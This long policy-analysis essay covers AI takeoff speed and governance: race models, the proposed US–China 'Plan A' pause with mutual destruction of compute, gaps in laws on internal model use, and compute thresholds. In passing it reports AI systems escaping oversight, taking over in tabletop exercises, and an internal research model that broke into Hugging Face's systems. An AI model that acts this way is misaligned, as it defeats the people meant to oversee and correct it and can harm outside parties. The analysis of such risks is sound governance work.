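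One company's restraint achieves much less. If one adopts the 0.06% share alone, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Safety commitments without a speed limit have a similar weakness. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and independent audits but doesn't restrict the pace of development. When Gan requires every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety research, the companies put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. The model probably exaggerates this shift, because its companies have no customer revenue to lose.

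Fewer competitors would also slow the race. Two companies would put 11% of their compute into capability research, while four would put in the maximum the model allows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. It also finds that giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market.

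The 18 months and the 50% share are inputs. Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until racing companies choose that share, so the paper doesn't establish that real companies would race this fast. With the strength of the contest held fixed, the length of takeoff changes how they behave:

| Takeoff with 50% for capability research | Takeoff when companies race | Risk when they race | Risk under a common rule |
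|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7.0 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 75% | 5.8% |
| 36 months | 39.2 months | 66% | 3.8% |

Competition makes a fast takeoff faster and a slow one slightly slower. Each month of a short takeoff is more dangerous than a month of a long one, so companies gain more by rushing through it. The common rule lowers the risk at all of these lengths, so whether it helps doesn't depend on speed in this model. It does depend on safety research, because if that research achieved nothing, the companies wouldn't choose to slow down and a common rule wouldn't require them to.

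A foreign rival removes most of the common rule's benefit. At a 0.06% research share, the follower country would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. With the usual amount of safety research, the best constant research share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which leaves a global risk of 57%.

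## A scenario test: a US–China pause while compute grows

Gan's models represent a government as a payoff and a treaty as a rate of discovery. This makes the models solvable, but it leaves out elections, troops, factory sites and much else that could cause an agreement to fail. Scenario analysis includes these details. An analyst writes out how a policy would unfold as a dated sequence of events, with each actor responding to what the others have done, and looks for the point where the policy fails.

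AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends asking at every step of a scenario what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor could do better by behaving differently. A treaty fails this test if a country would gain by breaking it and the scenario's writer has just assumed that it won't. The method can also reveal rules whose effects come too late. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a company uses a possibly misaligned model to do research 50 times as fast, with a Chinese rival two months behind. A law that made developers liable for harm might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but AI Futures Project can't see how it would change what happens next.

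Scenario planning is a related exercise that compares strategies across several plausible futures, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* explains. CFG distinguishes the multi-branch scenarios of Shell and the UN's climate panel from Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a single story written in 2021. Several futures are better for choosing between plans, though a single detailed story is better for finding the flaws in a particular plan.

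### What Plan A proposes

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly everything) from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, summarises the deal. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as good as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. If that succeeds, they give aligned AI final control over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040.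 The deal would therefore stretch takeoff, which Plan A predicts would otherwise be quick, over several years.

Most of the progress in those years comes from more chips rather than better algorithms. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suspects that much of the misalignment risk comes from new kinds of AI, which could break existing safety methods, and that larger models of a familiar kind add only a little. Companies would have to publish their research, so they would have less reason to invest in new algorithms. Some readers doubted this, because a company can still profit from being first. One of them says that Romeo Dean, a member of the team, has accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

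The plan doesn't freeze AI completely, partly because inspectors would miss some chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a secret project using the missed 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so the open projects have to make progress in that time. Kokotajlo adds that people who worry about secret projects should worry even more about the present race, because if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could probably do it in a few months. If takeoff is slow because compute limits it, a treaty that covers most of the world's compute is fairly easy to enforce.

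That is a good argument about the chips outside the treaty, but it doesn't apply to the much larger stock that would build up inside it.

### The dry-tinder objection

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies the overhang argument to this particular deal and puts numbers on it. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. Growth then slows, and compute increases by another factor of 100 by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so

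speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases)

A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, which gives 5² = 25. A 10,000-fold increase gives 5⁴ = 625, which Forethought rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

The fivefold figure is an estimate, and Gan's model uses a gentler one, in which research speed grows with the square root of compute. The choice makes less difference than one might expect:

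| Deal collapses in | Compute since 2030 | Length of a one-year explosion at fivefold per tenfold | Length with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

Kokotajlo's own guess for 2033 is about a month. No legislature could do much in any of these periods. The two rows describe different dangers, though, because a collapse in 2033 would come during takeoff, while by 2040 companies in the scenario already have top-expert AI. The last row is therefore about the further step to superintelligence.

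Unused algorithms would build up as well. Under Plan A, companies are allowed to research new methods, but the international consortium that runs the deal decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke away could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. The number of companies and countries with enough compute for a dangerous explosion would also grow during the 2030s, and each would have a reason to move first if it feared another was about to.

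### If takeoff would have been fast anyway

The harm from this depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought gives two extreme cases. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction is 10%, the deal could cause the fast explosion that people wanted to avoid.

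The formula for research output gave a similar contrast earlier for an eightfold growth in chips. Plan A's hundredfold stock makes it much sharper, again with 1,000 times the research labour:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed on the original chips | Speed on 100 times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (compute is a severe bottleneck) | 2 times | 182 times |
| 2 (labour largely replaces experiments) | 266 times | 433 times |

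The extra chips make research about 91 times as fast with a severe bottleneck, but only about 60% faster without one. (They could also run more AI researchers, which would raise both figures in the last column.)

It is also possible to work out how likely a collapse would have to be before the deal did more harm than good. Let r be the risk of catastrophe without the deal, h the risk if the deal holds, and c the risk if it collapses. The deal raises the overall risk if

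probability of collapse > (r − h) ÷ (c − h)

Assume for illustration that h is 5%. For the pessimist, r is 99% and c can't exceed 100%, so the deal is worth signing unless the chance of collapse is above about 99%. For the optimist, r is 10%. If a collapse would raise that to 50%, the deal does net harm once the chance of collapse passes 11%.

An 11% chance of collapse within ten years is a low threshold. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for decades before they lapsed in 2026. So the optimist has a strong case against Plan A, unlike the pessimist, who has almost none.

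The forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* falls between these extremes. It gives about a 60% chance that AI would compress at least three years of progress into one without additional compute.

One reader of the dry-tinder post objected to the arithmetic because some steps take time however much compute a developer has. If a trial takes a week to give a result, a developer with a thousand times the chips can run more trials that week, but still has to wait until the end of it for the first results. Compressing a year into a day would mean getting around nearly every such delay immediately, with no chance to check whether the workarounds worked.

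Even a few fixed delays would make the explosion much longer. If a tenth of a one-year explosion is waiting that chips can't shorten, the explosion would take about seven weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 and five weeks if it collapsed in 2040. The one-day figure is therefore hard to believe. But seven weeks is still alarmingly short, and developers would have done some of the waiting already, because the deal lets them study algorithms that it forbids them to use.

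### Mutual destruction of compute

AI Futures Project would address the problem by making the new compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its new ones in Canada. New chips would also stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the other's new compute, and any race would resume with roughly the chips that existed before the deal. Kokotajlo thinks destroying compute at these foreign sites would be less likely to start a war than missile strikes on a rival's own territory.

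The safeguard fails if the other side notices a breach too late. Forethought worries that even a few days could be too long, because a cheating country could copy its models and research out of the data centres before an attack. To catch breaches quickly, Kokotajlo relies on the rule that companies publish their research. Logs from the data centres would appear online in real time, where foreign governments, academics and rival companies could read them. With monthly audits, a company could cheat for weeks before the next check.

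That should make detection much faster, but people would still have to agree on what they had seen. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that radar can show when missiles are in the air, but nothing equivalent can show that a training run is dangerous. That depends on the judgement of experts who often disagree. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement added that the plan itself admits a cheat could hide forbidden research inside monitored work.

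Destruction might also be too slow. The cheating country could land troops to defend its data centres, or it could have secretly disabled the shutdown codes. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own foreign data centres. It also warns that once Europe or another power catches up, the United States might have to trust China, its main rival, to destroy European data centres that only China could reach. Kokotajlo would use both the codes and the foreign sites in case one failed, and he expects hard bargaining over who gets the power to destroy what.

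Forethought worries most about whether a government would go through with destroying the compute of a country that broke the deal. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking, but here it would discourage a country from punishing a cheater. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American compute and lose its own, or leave both intact and join the race.

Destroying each other's compute wouldn't even help China in the race. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, beyond the other's reach, in proportion to its share of compute before the deal, which was 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If only the stored chips survived, China would fall from about half of America's compute to a tenth. To prevent a quick rebuild, both countries would also have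 to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be enormous, and considers that an advantage. If destruction caused only small losses, countries would threaten it over tariffs. Because the losses would be so large, a government would use it only to prevent something worse, such as permanently losing power. He accepts that if an American company started an intelligence explosion with a fairly convincing safety argument, other countries might not dare to respond. He thinks even that would be better than the present race, because the world would have had several years to examine the argument.

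This defence is reasonable if governments judge the danger correctly. But Kokotajlo's greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, and a government that makes this mistake has no reason to destroy anything. Also, as compute accumulates, an explosion would be faster and destroying the compute would cost more, so the threat to destroy it becomes less believable as the danger grows. Gan's bargaining model has a similar difficulty, since a country that fears a race enough may not carry out its threat to restart one.

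Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but also the chance for a person to notice a false alarm. *Is it Actually a Deal?* also warns that a country could trigger the destruction for reasons other than a violation, such as its economy depending less on AI than its rival's. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that transparency and mutual destruction would be a significant improvement even if governments had to settle each dispute as it came up.

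### Holding back the chips instead

Forethought proposes the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new compute and new chip factories but let software advance slowly. If that deal collapsed, developers would have to build more chips before they could use them, which takes a long time. Without a 25-fold speed-up from stored compute, there would be much less need to bomb a data centre.

The main drawback of holding compute fixed is that developers can't use extra compute to make AI safer. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. A more efficient design might reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. If readable reasoning needs ten times as much compute, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year can make up the difference in less than two years. A developer with fixed compute has to accept a tenfold slowdown or switch to neuralese.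 Forethought concedes that this is a serious disadvantage, but replies that researchers will eventually need to learn to align neuralese systems anyway.

Spies can also steal a training method but not a chip factory, so progress in software would help secret projects more than progress in hardware would. To counter this, Forethought suggests tightening security, favoring algorithms that work only at large scale, and developing software that runs badly on the hardware a secret project would have.

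Each side claims that its approach is easier to reverse. Forethought argues that governments should let software advance first, because they will learn more about which approach is safer and can allow more chips later if they need them. If they let the number of chips grow first and then found that mutual destruction didn't work, they would have to get rid of very valuable data centres and factories. Kokotajlo answers that governments can always get rid of data centres but can't uninvent an algorithm.

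Kokotajlo is right about what is physically possible, but Forethought has the better argument about what governments would do. A government that hesitates to destroy its data centres in an emergency is very unlikely to destroy them just to change strategy. But the software route isn't fully reversible either, because every better algorithm permanently makes the world's existing chips more dangerous. Neither side is very sure. Forethought only leans towards starting with software, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres.

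The choice depends partly on how fast takeoff would be without more chips. If compute is the bottleneck, a fixed stock of chips keeps takeoff slow almost by itself, and Plan A would remove that protection. If better algorithms are enough for an explosion, freezing the stock doesn't prevent one. Governments would then have to control software under either plan, but Forethought's version deliberately allows software to improve.

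A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that governments could control software at all, and wrote a short scenario to explain why. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI subtly smarter, and a lenient regulator approves it. American officials, who are also handling complaints about bias and ocean wildlife, raise the matter only after European and American companies have copied the method. The reader thought that controls on software would slow progress by no more than half, and preferred to dismantle the chip supply chain, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild.

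A member of the team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would matter far more if nobody else had many. The reader answered that GPUs mostly wear out after about five years.

### How much one story can prove

The Indian example identifies a step that Plan A needs to explain, though it doesn't show that regulators would fail. Finding such steps is the main use of a scenario. Forethought could calculate its 25-fold speed-up only because the plan included dates and growth rates. Writing a pause into the story likewise revealed a need for verification technology that didn't exist yet, so Plan A was revised to include a crash programme to develop it.

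A scenario can't show how likely its events are. AI Futures Project warns that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of whatever they have imagined in detail, and that even an author's best guess about the future may be improbable. Readers may also struggle to tell a scenario's advice from its forecasts. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi (2026) discusses this complaint by Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, and mentions a supplement published to distinguish the two.

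The choice of starting point matters even more here. Plan A begins in a world where superintelligence would otherwise arrive in about 2030, so we can learn little from it about a world where scarce compute would have kept takeoff slow. To test that case, someone would have to write a second scenario with a different starting point.

Playing a scenario many times gives slightly better evidence. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In about ten, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and these exercises went much better on average. Roughly two of the ten still ended in an AI takeover. In those games, the players limited how much compute developers could use but didn't check what the developers used it for. Alignment research made little progress for several years, then a new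 US administration lifted the limits and AI advanced very quickly to superintelligence.

Ten games run by the people who wrote the plan are far too few to estimate how often such a deal would collapse. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks even a partial version of Plan A could work if it kept verification and very strong transparency. The failures fit his view, since the players in those games had given up the transparency. But inspections and public logs are meant to catch cheating, and in those games the limits ended because a new government openly abandoned them.

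## Laws that restrict public release but not internal use

Many AI laws apply mainly when a company offers a model to the public. Like the compute limits in those tabletop exercises, they leave the company's own use of AI largely unchecked, so it can meanwhile use the same model to build its successor. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses. A stronger claim is that regulating products can make takeoff faster. The gaps in the laws are well documented, but there is much less evidence about how companies respond to them.

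### How a rule for products could speed up research

If a law makes each release slower or more expensive, for instance by requiring a licence or a long safety review, the developer sells less and can move some of the chips and engineers that would have served customers to capability research. The public and most officials see only an older model while the company uses the newest one internally. A law that protects jobs could also free resources for research, even if it isn't about research. If a state forbids AI to do legal or medical work, demand for inference falls, but an AI that can do AI research is as valuable to its developer as before.

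Other effects work against this. A company that loses revenue from customers will buy fewer chips later. Customers also produce data, and AI Futures Project worries that companies could train on the logs of their public services, or pay an outside firm to generate training data with their own models. Rivals learn from released models, so a late release may slow the followers even if it speeds up the leader.

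Timing largely determines which effect is stronger. A company can move its existing chips to research quickly, whereas lost revenue reduces its compute only as new purchases fall. Gan's single-developer model gives a rough idea of the sizes. Suppose a law halves the customers' 45% share of compute on the first day of takeoff and the developer moves the difference into capability research. That raises research's share from 50% to 72.5%, which under the model's square-root rule makes research 20% faster. Suppose also that lost revenue slows the growth of compute. Takeoff would then last:

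| Takeoff without the law | Compute still doubles every 6 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7.8 months | 8.2 months | 8.6 months |
| 18 months | 16.0 months | 17.5 months | 19.6 months |
| 36 months | 33.2 months | 38.8 months | 47.2 months |

If funding holds up, the law shortens takeoff at every speed. If funding falls and compute doubles every eight months, the law shortens takeoffs of less than about 22 months and lengthens slower ones. If compute doubles every 12 months, that threshold is about 12 months. These inputs are guesses, and the law never shortens takeoff by more than three months. But the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, because the extra research comes first and the loss of funding builds up later.

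The size of both effects also depends on the market. A delayed release frees little compute if customers keep using the previous model. It reduces funding only slightly if investors are paying mainly for the prospect of automated research, since they might invest just as much in a company with nothing new to sell.

### What the laws say about internal use

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They looked at when duties begin, what makes a company reassess a system, and what regulators can find out. In all four, the scope was unclear, the assessments suited finished products better than systems that change every week,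 and regulators had no independent way to learn which internal systems exist.

| Rules | Does internal use trigger duties? | What regulators receive about internal models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if a company puts a system into service for its own use | Mainly a high-level safety framework, plus reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but the law doesn't define "extensive" internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months, and incident reports within 15 days |
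| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| Senate bill | Developers must cooperate, but the ban covers only release | Code, data and model weights on request |

The Senate bill comes closest to restricting only public release. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a very capable internal system for years, in breach of its duty to cooperate, and nobody would find out unless an employee reported it or the company released the system. The government could demand the model's weights, but only if it already knew which company had them.

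The two state laws go further by requiring large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But both laws require a public transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party.

What regulators learn from this depends heavily on the developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one it chooses. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state to agree to any change. California's legislators had also considered making internal risk assessments public. According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly, they dropped this idea in favour of confidential summaries.

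Developers also decide which changes to a model are large enough to report. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change counted as substantial under the company's own criteria. The next quarterly summary would cover the new system but omit the underlying test results. Over a nine-month takeoff, regulators would get about three such summaries.

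Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), which Kwon and Casper draw on, sets out four ways to read the Act as covering it and tests them against objections. On one reading, a model counts as being on the market once the company builds it into a system for its own use. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify.

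In *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the law firm Weil advises that purely internal models are generally outside the EU AI Act unless they are essential to a product or service or affect individuals' rights. Another firm, Freshfields, notes that the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some internal uses. An AI that builds the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product, so even under Weil's reading, the Act might cover the internal use that matters most for takeoff.

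Kwon and Casper expect that regulators would then receive mainly the high-level framework, because the Code requires detailed model reports only for models on the market. But if internal use counts as being on the market, developers should have to submit the detailed reports too. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a developer can reasonably argue for sending less.

### What has changed since January 2026

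*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text still doesn't define extensive internal use or require developers to register their models, only their names, addresses, owners and contacts. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November.

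New York will keep the incident reports and internal-use summaries out of public records, and from January 2028 it will publish an annual report with anonymised totals of incidents. If a one-year takeoff began the day the law took effect, the public would see the first totals only after the takeoff had ended.

Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California has yet to address. In a fast takeoff, gathering evidence first has the same drawback as waiting for harm.

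The EU's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that the EU's AI Office used them three weeks later to demand details of leading laboratories' security practices. The EU can therefore question the largest developers directly, which narrows the third gap there, at least for companies it already knows about.

The US government has focused on public release. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them. Participation is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the testing standards are secret. As CBS News describes it, the order doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research during those 30 days, which would be a ninth of a nine-month takeoff. CNA's *Do AI companies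 have to disclose dangerous incidents?* adds that no general federal rule requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they discover in testing.

A draft bill from Anthropic would let a federal judge halt a model's use as well as its release at the government's request, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government would have to show a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. That might stop one visibly dangerous model, but it is a poor fit for a company whose well-behaved models are making research much faster, because speed isn't one of the listed dangers.

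### What companies do before release

Developers use their best models internally for "weeks or months" before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). That range is too wide to show whether regulation has lengthened the gap. SB 53 requires a developer's transparency report to give the release date, but not the date when employees started using the model or the share of compute that goes to research. The two omitted figures would best test the claim about product rules, and Kwon and Casper offer no data on either.

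Gan's split of compute is an assumption, so it can't replace the missing data on how companies actually divide theirs. AI Futures Project suggests that companies publish their compute allocations or share them with outside assessors, but doubts that many would do so on their own, since it isn't in their competitive interest.

The same delay in public release creates a larger gap between internal and public models in a fast takeoff. If the usefulness of models for research doubles every 18 months, a three-month delay makes the internal model only about 12% more useful than the public one. If usefulness doubles every three months, the internal model is twice as useful. Outsiders who judge progress from public products would therefore underestimate it most during a fast takeoff, when they most need to keep up.

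An unreleased model can also harm outsiders directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI itself reported that an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role". A rule that applied only to models on sale wouldn't have covered that model.

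None of this shows that product rules caused the internal use, since companies already have ample reason for it. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude plays a very active part in designing its successor, and OpenAI's Sam Altman as aiming for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. They argue that such incentives may keep the most capable systems internal, where oversight is weakest. That is plausible, but they rely on the text of laws and a few public statements, and they don't compare companies before and after a rule.

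The state laws are probably too light to speed up or slow down takeoff much. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release, so the report needn't delay the product. The argument about displaced compute applies much more to a licence that takes six months to obtain, or to a ban on selling AI for large categories of work.

### Why these rules do more good in a slow takeoff

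Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a good economic case for holding products back. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries that have already switched can't go back. Gradual adoption is best because society learns while it waits. As long as no disaster happens, the odds that one ever will fall over time:

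odds after t years = initial odds × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming. Suppose the initial probability that one is coming is 20%, and that it would take two years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.5 per year. The probability falls to 2% after five years without a disaster, but only to 17% after five months. Restricting products during a slow takeoff therefore gives a government time to discover which uses are safe, but during a fast one it would learn very little before takeoff ended.

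This case for caution also depends on where the damage occurs. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that only industries that use the technology suffer damage, and that the technology improves at the same rate no matter how many industries adopt it. Under these assumptions, a model that never leaves the laboratory does no damage, and slowing its adoption can't speed up research. The assumptions are reasonable for their examples, such as chatbots that harm schoolchildren's learning or systems that spread disinformation. They also suit much of a slow takeoff, in which AI spreads through the economy for years and causes many of its problems there.

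In a fast takeoff, AI may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe while most of the economy still hardly uses it. The main danger would then come from research inside a few companies, which a law that restricts only public release doesn't limit and may speed up. The law's effect would depend on takeoff speed if it prevented accidents over a five-year takeoff but gave developers extra chips for research during a five-month one.

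A release rule could still lower the risk in a fast takeoff, for example by keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists, or from rivals who would train their own models on its outputs. These benefits could outweigh a research speed-up as large as the one in the table. The rule does the most harm if its benefits come mainly from learning over time and it frees a lot of compute.

### Reporting, customer floors and older models

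The least disruptive remedy is to make companies report more about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the useful information into four categories: what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has, and who is responsible for decisions. Developers could publish some of this and report the rest confidentially to regulators.

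Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls it. A "research prototype" would count as deployed once the company relied on its work or gave it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would still depend on the company to tell them when this happened. Requiring compliance once a company's total inference compute on a model passed a set limit would be easier to check, but would match the danger less closely. Kwon and Casper also consider continuous logs and regular inspections, and note that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with access to real-time data.

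One penalty they mention, forbidding a company to release products until its internal use complies with the rules, could backfire. The company would lose customers but keep its research, and it could use the chips that had served those customers to speed that research up. A fine, or a limit on the internal use itself, wouldn't have this effect.

Reporting slows development only if a government acts on it. AI Futures Project's proposed minimum share of compute for customers, perhaps 70%, would directly prevent a developer from shifting that compute to research. If a release rule reduced demand, the developer would have to serve older models, cut its prices or leave chips idle. It could also keep earning money from products already on the market.

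Companies could get around such a floor by generating training data before it took effect, or by counting a contractor that makes such data as a customer. AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and having auditors with extensive access check that the customers are real. A floor also slows research. In Gan's model, slower research lowers the risk only if safety research works.

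The other remedy is the nine-month research-model lag. The public would normally get a model before the company's researchers could use it, reversing the usual order. AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would help society respond. The company could still shift chips from serving customers to research, but the AI helping with that research would be older.

The lag doesn't require a company to release anything, though. If a safety review held a model back for a year after training, the researchers would have it three months before the public. A government that wants both rules therefore has to keep its release reviews shorter than the lag.

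Enforcing the lag would require auditors to see what each model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Some work would be hard to classify even if companies were honest. For example, an engineer might use the newest model to speed up the software that answers customers' questions, and the same improvement could make the next training run faster.

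## Limits on chips and data centres

Auditors can count chips, though they may struggle to decide which tasks qualify as AI research. Governments can therefore restrict large training runs, limit who may buy advanced chips, or slow the construction of data centres. These rules work best against a takeoff that depends on adding hardware. If better algorithms drive takeoff, developers can make faster progress with the chips they already have, and a chip shortage might push them to look harder for such algorithms.

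Gan's single-developer model gives a sense of the difference. If compute grew more slowly than its usual doubling every six months, from the first day, takeoff would last:

| Takeoff without the limit | Compute doubles every 12 months | Every 24 months | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 10 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| 18 months | 22 months | 26 months | 32 months |
| 36 months | 52 months | 70 months | 121 months |

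A complete freeze on new chips lengthens a three-year takeoff to ten years but adds less than three months to a nine-month one, because few new chips would have arrived in nine months anyway. The table leaves out any effect of scarcity on how well developers use their chips, and that effect is the main point in dispute.

### Training-compute thresholds

Most thresholds now in force only determine which developers have legal duties. They are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a revenue test, and neither law prohibits training above its threshold.

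Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and puts the largest runs today at about 10²⁶. Under that cap, more chips would no longer produce bigger models. But developers could legally match today's best models once their algorithms became 100 times as efficient.

Nobody knows how long that would take. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates that start at a threefold efficiency gain per year. Its own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold for matching capabilities that already exist.

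| Efficiency gain | Time until algorithms are 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold a year (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2 years |
| 60-fold a year (top of MIRI's range) | 13 months |
| 2-fold every 13 months (if training compute stays fixed) | 7 years |

If AI made this research ten times as fast, the two years in the second row would shrink to about ten weeks. A fixed cap could therefore work through much of a slow takeoff but fail early in a fast one unless officials kept lowering it.

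The bottom row is much more encouraging, and comes from experiments on the sources of past progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with and without various innovations. Most innovations helped only a little. The Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, counted in doublings. Both changes help more as compute grows. The Transformer needed about 1/6 of the older design's compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and about 1/77 at the scale of 2017.

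According to Forethought, a cap on compute would slow efficiency gains. With the compute developers actually used, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, or one doubling every 13 months.

Seven years is probably too optimistic for a cap of 10²⁴, since innovations would help more at that scale than at 10¹⁸. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. And Epoch AI thinks much recent progress came from better training data, which may not need more compute to be useful. Still, the experiments are a good reason to doubt that a cap would erode as fast as the headline estimates imply.

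### The shift from training to inference

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares threshold regimes and finds that they all count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites evidence that using ten times the inference compute can help as much as using 3 to 10 times the training compute, until the gains level off. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times the inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Ord thinks OpenAI's deep research tool may already outperform a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while falling below the 10²⁶ threshold.

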